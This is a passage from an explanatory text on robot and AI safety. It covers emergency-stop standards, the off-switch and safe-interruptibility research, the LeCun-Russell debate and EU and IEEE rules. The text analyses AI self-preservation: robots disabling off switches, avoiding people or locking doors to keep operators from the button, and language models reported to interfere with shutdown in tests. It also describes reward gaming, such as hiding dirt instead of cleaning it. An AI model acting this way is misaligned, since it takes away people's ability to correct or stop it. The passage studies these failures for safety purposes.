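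Accidents with physical robots, such as the factory deaths that Layne counted, have looked different. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) cites American investigators who found that an "inadequate safety culture" contributed to the crash of an automated Uber test vehicle. That cause fits none of the five headings because it concerns how a company managed its testing.

A plausible reason for the difference is that few robots keep learning from rewards while they work among people. Engineers usually train them in simulation, where a robot that exploits a flaw in its reward does no damage and the engineers can correct the reward before they build or release anything. The lack of well-known cases is therefore weak evidence of what a robot would do if it kept learning in a real office. A laboratory could test this fairly cheaply by rewarding a robot whenever its camera detects no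 dirt, leaving a cloth within its reach, and counting how often it covers the dirt instead of cleaning it.

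## The emergency stop and the off switch

Industrial robots have a red button that stops them, and safety engineers have spent decades making sure it works. They mainly ask whether the signal from the button will reach the motors. In 2016, two groups of alignment researchers wrote about a related problem: a robot that learns or plans may have a reason to keep people from using its off switch.

### How an emergency stop works

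Engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine, called stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises the definitions, which come from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Stop category | What the robot does | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power immediately | Off |
| 1 | Brakes under control, then loses power | Off |
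| 2 | Brakes under control and holds its position | On |

On this company's arms, the red button triggers a category 1 stop. The arm slows down along its programmed path and loses power once it has stopped. A light curtain or scanner usually triggers a category 2 stop, so that the robot can resume work quickly after somebody walks past. A category 0 stop works without the motors, but the arm then depends entirely on its brakes and may stop off its path.

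The program that moves the arm may contain errors, so the stop must not depend on it. *Robot stopping functions*, part of a manual for ABB robots, describes emergency stops that act through dedicated safety inputs. The button typically opens two electrical contacts, and either one is enough to stop the robot. Universal Robots has its emergency stop certified at PL d, the same level as the gate switch in the casting cell. Its design is Category 3 (unrelated to the stop categories), which means that a single fault, such as one contact welding shut, does not disable the stop.

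The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines. The button must be clearly visible, quick to reach and working in every operating mode. Once pressed, the stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the button, and releasing it must not restart the machine. A worker can therefore press the button and use both hands to free a trapped colleague. A manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for instance because the machine would take just as long to stop.

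The regulation also requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them. If a person takes one second to react to an arm moving at 1 m/s, the arm travels a metre before they press the button. Robert Williams, whom a cart struck from behind in 1979, would probably have had no time to press one, and a lockout would have protected him better.

### When cutting the power causes harm

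A robot that loses power may drop its load or let its arm sink. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires that a stop create no additional risks and that no piece the machine is holding fall or fly out. For a fixed arm, springs and brakes are usually enough to meet this requirement.

Walking robots are harder to stop safely. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, by Prather, Keller and other members of an IEEE study group (2025), draws on data about more than 160 humanoid models. The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. One that walks on two legs has to keep balancing, so in a serious failure it could fall on a toddler, a pet or an elderly person and trap them. Most existing robot standards assume a machine that stays upright without having to balance.

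If the centre of mass of a 66 kg humanoid robot drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases 66 × 9.8 × 0.7, or about 450 joules. In the earlier example of a factory robot hitting a worker's chest, the force limit corresponded to about 1.6 joules. A person under the humanoid would not absorb all 450 joules, but even a small share would be far more than 1.6.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, may be more dangerous than whatever made somebody press the button. Speed makes this worse. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a humanoid that ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of about 7 m/s. It had its own lane, but nobody could safely cut its power if it were running at that speed on a pavement.

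A humanoid could instead slow down, kneel and then switch off its motors, as in a category 1 stop. For those few seconds it needs working motors, sensors and balancing software. Engineers can keep this software separate from the program that chooses the robot's tasks, but the robot still needs it to stop safely, unlike an arm with good brakes. If the balancing software has failed, the only protection left may be to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

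ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots of this kind. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and it covers only industrial sites.

### Why a coffee robot would protect its off switch

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the alignment version of the problem in a 1951 radio talk. He suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but this did not reassure him. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote the talk and ask how difficult it would be to turn off the power. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had summarized the difficulty that year: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

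Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot can disable its switch first, which takes a little time and lowers its score by 0.1 points.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points.
- If it disables the switch, it can expect 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 points.

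The robot scores more by disabling the switch, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. It would do so whenever the chance of an interruption was above 1%. The designer could subtract 5 points for tampering with the switch, which would reduce the expected score for disabling it to 4.9. But if the robot could avoid people by taking a longer route that lost 0.2 points, its expected score would be 9.8, still higher than the 9.5 for taking the shorter route with the switch working. Like the penalty for breaking the vase, the penalty for tampering covers only what the designer thought of.

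The argument applies only to a robot that can recognize that being switched off would lower its chance of success. A Roomba cannot, so it has no reason to guard its switch. A more capable robot might work this out by planning ahead, or it might learn from experience that it gets less reward when people are nearby.

### Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute studied how a robot could learn this. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Carrying is more important to the owner. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward.

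Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay inside and sort boxes, even in dry weather. Its reward function was correct, and the person was right to rescue it from the rain, but it learned from the rescues to neglect the more important job. In another setting, a robot might learn to disable the button instead.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treated an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in the world. When a person presses the button, the robot has to take a particular action, such as shutting down. Whether this distorts what it learns depends on the learning method.

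Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods for estimating how much reward will follow from each action. Q-learning values going outside by the best action available there, which is carrying a box. Sarsa values it by the action the robot actually takes next, which is a forced shutdown half the time. Ignoring the extra time a trip takes, going outside is worth 1 under Q-learning and 0.5 under Sarsa, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong corrected Sarsa by having it learn from the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it.

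"Safely Interruptible Agents" proved that Q-learning and a corrected version of Sarsa eventually learn the right behaviour despite interruptions. It also proved a similar result for an idealised agent far more capable than any that a real computer could run, as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligence would necessarily resist shutdown. The paper left open whether the same could be done for policy search, which adjusts a robot's behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action. This gap is important because engineers now train many walking robots and language models with such methods.

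#### A button that sometimes does nothing

The proofs also require something that no safety engineer would accept in an emergency stop. A robot that people always interrupt in the same place might never learn what happens there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let it ignore some interruptions, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as it learns. In one of their schedules, the robot obeys the button at step t with probability

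θ = 1 − c / log(t)

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the robot still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. The draw is repeated at every step, so someone who kept pressing would usually lose only a moment, and a designer could choose a much smaller c at the cost of slower learning. Even so, European law requires an emergency stop to work at all times. A real warehouse robot would need a separate button that always worked, and its designers would have to accept that pressing it might interfere with learning.

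The method has another drawback. A robot that learns nothing from interruptions will go out into the rain again tomorrow, and somebody will have to fetch it again. That is tolerable if the reward function is correct, as Orseau and Armstrong assume, but if the person pressed the button because the reward function was wrong, the robot ought to learn from the interruption.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took that approach. Their robot tries to do what a person values but is uncertain what that is, so it treats the person's use of the switch as information. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. If U is positive the action is good for the person, and if U is negative it is harmful. The robot has three options:

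- It can act at once and prevent the person from interfering. The expected value is E[U], the average of U weighted by how likely the robot thinks each value is.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the person its plan and wait. A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. The expected value is E[max(U, 0)], because the person replaces every negative result with 0.

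Suppose the robot plans to clear a desk. The papers on it are probably rubbish but might be somebody's only copy of a contract, so the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −20.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 6 − 8 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by asking, so it has a reason to keep its switch working. The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so deferring to a rational person is never worse on average than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

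This works only if the person's choice depends on U. If the person flipped a coin to decide whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the assumption about knowledge explicit by adding a first move that sets U at random and reveals it only to the person.

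#### When the person makes mistakes

Real people sometimes press the switch for no good reason or fail to press it when they should. Suppose the robot assigns a 95% probability to U being 10, a 5% probability to U being −20, and a 20% probability to the person choosing wrongly.

Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. If the robot defers, the person allows a good action 80% of the time and a harmful one 20% of the time:

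0.95 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.6 − 0.2 = 7.4

The robot therefore acts without asking. It would defer only if the person's error rate were below about 9.5%. In the first example, deferring to the same unreliable person would still be worth 3.2, compared with −2 for acting, so the uncertain robot would ask. Whether the robot accepts the switch depends on both how sure it is and how good the person's judgement is.

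Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the person still errs 20% of the time when U is 10, their formula gives an error rate of about 6% when U is −20. Deferring is then worth about 7.5, so the robot still acts.

Sometimes people would want this. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its goal of driving safely to the school is already clear and the toddler cannot judge whether something is wrong.

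But the robot may be overconfident. Suppose the robot that is 95% sure should have been only 60% sure. It acts because it expects 8.5, but the true expected value is −2, and asking the unreliable person would have been worth 3.2. The off switch fails when the person most needs it, because the robot doesn't ask when it wrongly believes a harmful action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and they leave the effects of a wrong model for later work.

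Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with no idea what people value would keep asking about harmless tasks or choose useless ones. In the paper's calculations, extra uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from. This suggests that the most versatile robots will be the hardest to keep both useful and correctable.

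The simple game also makes the person the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. That would be harmless if it learned the right answer, but nobody could stop it if it learned the wrong one.

### Arnold and Scheutz's objection

Some people who worked with robots thought this attention to the button was misplaced. In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz of the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University accept for the sake of argument that the alignment researchers' methods work. They object that the system may already have done harm by the time somebody presses the button.

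In one of Arnold and Scheutz's examples, a rescue robot earns its reward by reporting the locations of wounded people after an earthquake. It finds that it can report more of them if it wounds the healthy people it meets. Someone can press the button after the first attack, but too late to help the first victim. Arnold and Scheutz also mention a driverless car that "unlearns" how to recognise pedestrians waiting at junctions, because it arrives sooner if it does not slow down for them. The passengers might notice only that the journey was quicker.

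They also complain that nobody says what misbehaviour would justify pressing the button. The 2016 papers mostly don't specify this, though Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot about to go over a cliff. An operator would need to know how much harm justifies a shutdown, and how to detect a bad decision before the robot carries it out. Engineers also leave the emergency stop to a person's judgement, but they have a list of hazards from their risk assessment, and scanners and gate switches respond to many of them automatically. Alignment researchers had no comparable list for a robot with a badly chosen goal.

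Arnold and Scheutz therefore want testing to start much earlier and continue for as long as the robot is in use. They propose an "ethical core", a layer beneath the robot's main program that secretly copies the program, tests the copy on moral problems in a simulation, and shuts down the real robot if the copy fails.

This could catch the rescue robot before it hurt anyone. But somebody would have to simulate an earthquake zone so well that the program could not tell it from a real one, and write tests that covered the right kinds of harm. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing the tests would not guarantee good behaviour. They would prefer a system whose explicit rules let engineers verify in advance what it will do, but expect many systems will not be built that way.

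The reply is that people need a way to stop a machine as a last resort, whatever else protects them. Tests can miss things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew exactly what a person valued might lack a fact that the person had. A coffee robot, for example, might not know that the kitchen floor had just collapsed. Arnold and Scheutz do not really dispute this. Their design includes a shutdown system, and they write that a big red button should be "just one form of back-up". The Machinery Regulation says much the same about emergency stops.

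Their criticism applies better to the press coverage of the work. Newsweek reported that Google's "big red button" could save the world from AI, but Arnold and Scheutz note that Orseau and Armstrong had not claimed this.

### LeCun and Russell argue about the coffee robot

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that AI never had to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that makes animals try to dominate others. Russell answered with the coffee robot example in an online discussion, which The Next Web reported in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019).

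In Russell's version, the robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot's best plan must include pressing that button, however small the chance that the person would interfere, and called this "a simple mathematical observation". This is correct if pressing the button has no penalty for the robot. If there is a penalty, as there was for disabling the switch in the example above, pressing the button is worthwhile only if the chance of interference is large enough.

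LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. He thought it would matter only if people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it such an objective. He gave five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on.
2. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. People would be able to add to the objective when unexpected bad behaviour appeared.
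4. Even a superintelligent machine would be physically vulnerable.
5. A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing power.

The first reply does not help anyone who needs to stop the robot before it reaches the kitchen, or who has told it to keep an office supplied with coffee all year. The third assumes that the robot would accept a new objective. A robot that resists being switched off because it could no longer fetch coffee has a similar reason to resist a new objective that would make it fetch less. The fifth is a prediction without evidence, and the second machine would also need a well-chosen objective.

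LeCun's second reply is the most serious. He compared the danger to building cars without brakes and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Russell replied that people were already giving powerful systems the wrong objectives, such as maximising clicks on social media. LeCun had pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong.

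The Facebook example supports both of them to some extent. People chose a poor objective for a system that reached billions of users, and they were able to change it. The software did nothing to stop them, so the case is weak evidence about a machine that could plan around its operators. Yoshua Bengio, who tried to summarise the discussion, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining 0.1% risk to humanity's future.

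A safety engineer would agree with LeCun that designers should include brakes, but would want to see the design and test it. Car brakes work wherever the driver is going, but LeCun's "safeguard terms" are part of the objective, so they work only if designers choose them well and the system pursues the objective they wrote.

The question now extends beyond toy problems. In laboratory tests since 2025, some language models have interfered with mechanisms meant to shut them down while they still had tasks to finish.

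### What each device covers

The emergency stop, like a speed limit on a separate circuit, works no matter what made the robot misbehave. If a coffee robot's program crashes while its arm is swinging a full pot, the software designed to make it defer to people stops working, but the emergency stop can still halt the arm. It also works if the robot is wrongly certain that it is doing the right thing. Engineers can estimate how often such a circuit will fail, but no one has a comparable figure for how often a trained robot would refuse to let people correct it.

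But the circuit does nothing until somebody presses the button. A robot could keep people from reaching the button by taking a longer route to avoid them or locking the kitchen door behind it, and its circuit would still pass an inspection. The circuit also doesn't stop a program that runs on several computers elsewhere and uses the robot as one of its tools. Engineers could respond to the locked door by adding a wireless stop, or a timer that halts the robot unless a person regularly renews its permission to run. A capable enough robot might find ways around these too, for example by persuading the person to keep renewing its permission.

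A robot that welcomes correction would not look for ways round the button. It might also ask before doing something harmful, which answers part of Arnold and Scheutz's complaint that the button comes too late. The same idea can apply to software without a body, which may have no single power switch to protect. So far, though, the guarantees come from small mathematical models in which the robot reasons correctly about a person who usually chooses well.

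European law now requires something close to both. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct the machine at all times. The machine must not change its own settings or rules while learning in ways that could create a hazard, and nothing may prevent it from stopping once somebody has given the command. An engineer can meet the last requirement with a well-designed circuit. For a robot capable enough to keep people away from the button, meeting the first would also require solving the problem that Russell and his colleagues were working on.

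## The European Parliament's robot resolution and the IEEE ethics guidelines

In January 2015 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on legal questions about robots and AI. Two years later Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to write rules for robots. By then the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, had started work on ethics guidelines for AI and autonomous systems. Both texts cover safe machines, the duties of their designers, and AI more intelligent than people. Until then, mostly different people had written about each of these subjects.

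### The warning in the first draft

Mady Delvaux, a socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote the committee's draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). It begins with recitals, which give reasons but request nothing. In one, Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She added that if people did not prepare, this could threaten their ability to control their own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

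Delvaux gave the conclusion of the argument for catastrophic risk without the reasoning. She did not mention badly stated goals or explain why a more intelligent machine would be hard to control. None of the draft's requests followed from the warning. In the paragraph on research, Delvaux asked for programmes with short-term checks on their results.

The final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), differs from the draft on several points.

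| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI could surpass human intellect | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Danger to human control and survival | Possible, if people do not prepare | Not mentioned |
| Control of intelligent machines | No general request | People should have control "at all times" |
| Research | Short-term checks on results | Possible long-term risks and opportunities |
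| Electronic persons | "specific rights and obligations" | Only "in the long run", with no mention of rights |
| Robots that learn more | Other parties are less responsible | Trainers are more responsible |

The European Parliament's record of committee amendments from October 2016 shows who wanted to change the warning. Three liberal members, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, proposed deleting the whole recital. Axel Voss, a German conservative, kept the forecast of "a few decades" but cut everything about danger. Delvaux kept the danger but changed the forecast to "a long-term perspective". The final sentence uses Delvaux's timing and, like Voss's version, leaves out the danger. None of these members attached a reason to their amendment, so it isn't clear whether they thought the warning was false, premature or out of place in a text on civil law.

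The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee sent to the full Parliament in January, already contained the short version. The committee had therefore removed the mention of the danger before most members voted.

But the numbered paragraphs, which contain the requests, became stronger. The committee added the call for human control "at all times" and asked for research into long-term risks. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might well prefer these two requests to one alarming recital. Still, the new wording is only weak evidence that the committee accepted the argument. The sentence on control comes between a wish for robots to complement people's abilities and a concern about children and elderly people becoming attached to them, so it may have been about ordinary supervision.

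Both versions ask for a law covering developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, only slightly longer than the Roboethics Roadmap's horizon. Delvaux's draft also asked the Commission to propose an update once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016. The committee dropped this request too, though it would have helped with distant risks.

#### A lawyer's view of the warning

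The committee had commissioned a study of the draft from Nevejans, a legal scholar at the University of Artois. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016) connected the warning with recent statements by Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and with Bill Joy's essay on self-replicating machines. She thought their statements had revived old fears of robots "not without justification". She wanted a European agency to identify and regulate, though perhaps not ban, research that could endanger humanity, such as research on robots that copy themselves, especially microscopic ones.

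Nevejans also wanted strict regulation of research that might make a robot conscious. She reasoned that conscious robots would be faster, more intelligent and almost immortal, and might displace people through natural selection. By the reasoning of alignment researchers, this misidentifies the source of the danger. A coffee robot could disable its off switch to protect its score without being conscious, and a rule about consciousness research would not apply to the people building it.

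Parliament did not take up the proposal to regulate dangerous research. Its resolution asks the Commission to consider an agency for robotics and AI that would mainly provide expertise and monitor how people use robots.

### Asimov's laws and the code for engineers

Delvaux's draft also contained a recital on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. It said that until robots became self-aware, if they ever did, the laws should be treated as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots, because the laws could not be converted into machine code. *Law-abiding robots* (Robohub, 2016) called this recital "eyebrow-raising" but described the draft as a whole as much more sedate than the news coverage of it.

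Nevejans objected that Asimov had made the laws vague on purpose to produce good plots, and had addressed them to robots, not people. The committee removed the reference to self-awareness and kept the rest. The claim that the laws cannot be converted into machine code is too strong, since Alan Winfield had already run a rule much like the first law on a small wheeled robot. It is fair if it means that nobody could program a robot to recognise every kind of harm.

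The British Principles of Robotics had also started from the same laws and turned them into duties for people. The resolution's voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers does the same, stating that it "should consider humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". This wording closely matches the second British principle, so roboethicists' ideas probably shaped the code directly, although the resolution does not cite the principles.

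The code is part of a longer charter, which includes rules for research ethics committees and model "licences" for designers and users. Its general principles are to do good, avoid harm, respect people's choices and distribute benefits fairly. Others are more specific:

- Designers should build in obvious kill switches, as long as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives.
- Designers should get a research ethics committee's approval before testing a robot in a real environment.
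- Designers should make it possible to reconstruct how a robot reached a decision.
- Funding bodies should ask for a risk assessment with every research proposal.
- Engineers should program robots with a model of which actions they can reverse, and how.

A safety engineer would find the clause on kill switches too lenient, because "reasonable design objectives" could include keeping the price down.

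The rule on reversibility is closer to alignment research. Pieter Abbeel and others had studied robots that explore only where they can return, but the charter seems to describe something simpler, like the undo command in a word processor. This would let a robot put back a plate it had moved to the wrong shelf, but would not help with a broken vase. The charter also does not explain how to distinguish a useful irreversible action, such as cracking an egg, from a harmful one.

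Parliament also asked for a register of advanced robots and a "black box" that records what a robot does and the logic behind its decisions, both of which roboethicists had recommended. The black box was not in Delvaux's draft. Parliament welcomed ISO's technical committee on robotics but left the details of mechanical safety to standards writers.

### Electronic persons

The most controversial clause was about who pays when a robot causes damage. Parliament thought existing liability law might not be enough for robots that learn from their own experience and behave unpredictably. It asked the Commission to examine options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

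Delvaux's draft said that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsible other parties should be. Suppose a kitchen robot knocks out a child's tooth, treatment costs €10,000, and a court attributes 60% of the robot's behaviour to its own learning. If the court reduced the other parties' responsibility in simple proportion, they would pay €4,000. The remaining €6,000 would have to come from the robot, which would need its own money. The draft allowed for this with a fund that could receive payments for the robot's services.

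Nevejans argued that legal personality for robots was useless. If a person acted on the robot's behalf, as people do for a company, the electronic person would be an elaborate fiction with no purpose. If nobody did, a machine without a will of its own would have to take part in legal life, which she considered impossible for a long time to come. She also asked whether a farm robot with rights could demand leave. She thought insurance and a fund would compensate victims better than legal personality would.

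The tooth example supports her argument about compensation. An electronic person can pay only what people have put into its fund, and they could put the same money into an insurance scheme without making the robot a person. Legal personality would matter mainly if it limited what the manufacturer had to pay, which Joanna Bryson had warned against.

The final resolution partly met this objection. It reversed the draft's rule, so that the more a robot learns, the more responsibility its trainer bears, and added that for now "responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". But it kept electronic personality on the list of options.

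#### The vote

The European Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. Its press release gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, and DW reported the same figures for and against. But *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in Parliament's database, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

The last dispute was about jobs. The committee's report had suggested examining a tax on robots' work, but the full Parliament removed that suggestion. In EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), Delvaux said she was pleased that Parliament had adopted the resolution but disappointed that a right-wing coalition had refused to consider possible harm to the labour market.

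#### The open letter

The Commission did not have to follow the resolution, but it had to give reasons if it refused. When it began work on an AI strategy, Nevejans organised an open letter against electronic personality, which she considered science fiction. In SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she says she wrote it "on the model of Elon Musk's". Musk was one of the best-known people warning about AI.

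The letter is dated 5 April 2018 and had 156 signatories by the time it reached the press. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) lists the roboticist Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory among them, and Gizmodo Australia names another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, alongside Nevejans. Five years later Sharkey said there was no evidence of an existential threat from AI.

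The signatories accused Parliament of overrating even the most advanced robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes them as saying the resolution rested on "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are. Euronews (2018) quotes them as calling electronic personality "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They also argued that making robots legal persons on the model of human beings might give the robots rights that conflicted with people's own, which would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. By June the letter had 257 signatories, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018).

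The signatories were right that no robot in 2018 could sensibly own money or answer for its actions, but Parliament had only asked the Commission to consider legal personality as one long-run option. The letter is also weak evidence of what roboticists thought about loss of control. Someone who feared superintelligence could still want manufacturers to pay for accidents, and might have even more reason to oppose giving legal rights to a machine that could resist correction.

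The Commission never proposed electronic persons. The letter may have influenced this, but the Commission had seemed unenthusiastic from the start. In the debate before the vote, reported in The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, Commissioner Carlos Moedas pointed out that laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots.

### What later EU law kept

The EU then addressed most of these subjects in separate laws. In 2024 it adopted a new product liability directive that covers software as well as physical goods and holds manufacturers liable for defects.

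The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It requires that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times, which makes something close to Parliament's wish for human control legally binding for machinery. The regulation is in force, but manufacturers do not have to comply until 20 January 2027, and the old directive applies until then. The published text originally gave 14 January. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, lists the corrected dates, and AREA (2026), an association of refrigeration contractors, still gave 20 January in its July update on EU legislation.

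The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to how risky their use is. It originally classed AI safety components in machines as high-risk, so a robot manufacturer would have had to satisfy both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed this in July 2026. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

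| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| AI Act: first banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI requirements for machinery | Depends on further acts by the Commission |

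According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, the Commission must carry over the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, whether the rules for robots end up equally protective will depend on how the Commission does this. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the relevant requirements. In practice, the change favours the safety engineers' approach, because a robot manufacturer can cover AI in the same assessment as crushing and electrical hazards.

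Loss of control, the danger that the committee cut from Delvaux's draft, also returned, but lawmakers addressed it in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models rather than in the law on machinery. These models include the large language models behind chatbots. The Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its recitals mention problems of control related to alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves.

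### Ethically Aligned Design

The IEEE published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016, while Parliament's committee was still revising its draft. More than a hundred people contributed, working in separate committees. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, chaired the whole initiative. He was a former president of the IEEE's robotics society, which had set up a committee on roboethics after Sanremo.

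Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute led the committee that wrote the IEEE guidelines' section on the safety of artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. Both organisations were founded or run by people concerned about catastrophic risk, so the section presents their view directly rather than a roboticist's account of it.

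Bourgon and Mallah's committee argued that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. It recommended that developers adopt a "safety mindset", looking for ways a system could go wrong before it does, and that they design safety in from the start, since adding it to a highly capable system later might be difficult. It also recommended that research institutions set up review boards for work on such systems, much as Yampolskiy and Fox had proposed in 2012. The committee wanted superintelligence to be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, not for one state or organisation. A nearly identical sentence appeared a month later among the Asilomar principles.

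A safety engineer would recognise the advice to put safe design first, because ISO 12100 has the same order of priorities. But the recommendations are much less specific than the standard. The committee gave review boards no test for deciding whether a system was too dangerous to build, and probably could not have written one in 2016.

Winfield helped lead another committee, which wrote the general principles. In 2016 these were human benefit, responsibility, transparency, and education and awareness. They could apply to a vacuum cleaner or a superintelligence, and they resemble the British principles he had co-written. A year later he called an out-of-control superintelligence a fantasy. He and Bourgon could contribute to the same document because neither had to accept or respond to the other's section.

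The second version, in December 2017, kept the section on superintelligence. The March 2019 edition had no such chapter. The IEEE called it the first edition because the earlier versions had been drafts for discussion. The missing chapter does not show that roboticists had rejected the topic, since the chapter on autonomous weapons disappeared too. But the general principles grew to eight, and the new ones dealt with matters such as control over personal data, operators' competence and evidence that a system works.

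The roboethicists' part of the initiative also led to technical standards. Winfield chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets testable levels of transparency, with different requirements for users, accident investigators and others. The section on superintelligence led to nothing comparable. It attached the IEEE's name to concerns about superintelligence, but it seems to have had little effect on how the organization's engineers worked.

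### BS 8611 and ethical hazards

The British standard BS 8611, published eight months before *Ethically Aligned Design*, combined two of the fields much more thoroughly. It applied the safety engineers' procedure of listing hazards, estimating risks and choosing measures to the roboethicists' concerns. It defined ethical harm as harm to psychological, social or environmental well-being. A robot could therefore cause harm without touching anyone, which is impossible under the definition in ISO 12100.

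The standard lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. For each, it suggests how to reduce the risk and how to check that the measure works. An assessment of the kitchen robot might include these rows:

| Ethical hazard | Example in the kitchen | Possible measure | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the robot as human | Child believes the robot is sad when left alone | Remove the sad face and voice | Ask children what they think it feels |
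| Loss of privacy | Camera records family arguments | Process images inside the robot and delete them | Inspect stored and transmitted data |
| Addiction to the robot | Parents leave the child with it all day | Limit its use as a companion | Survey families after six months |
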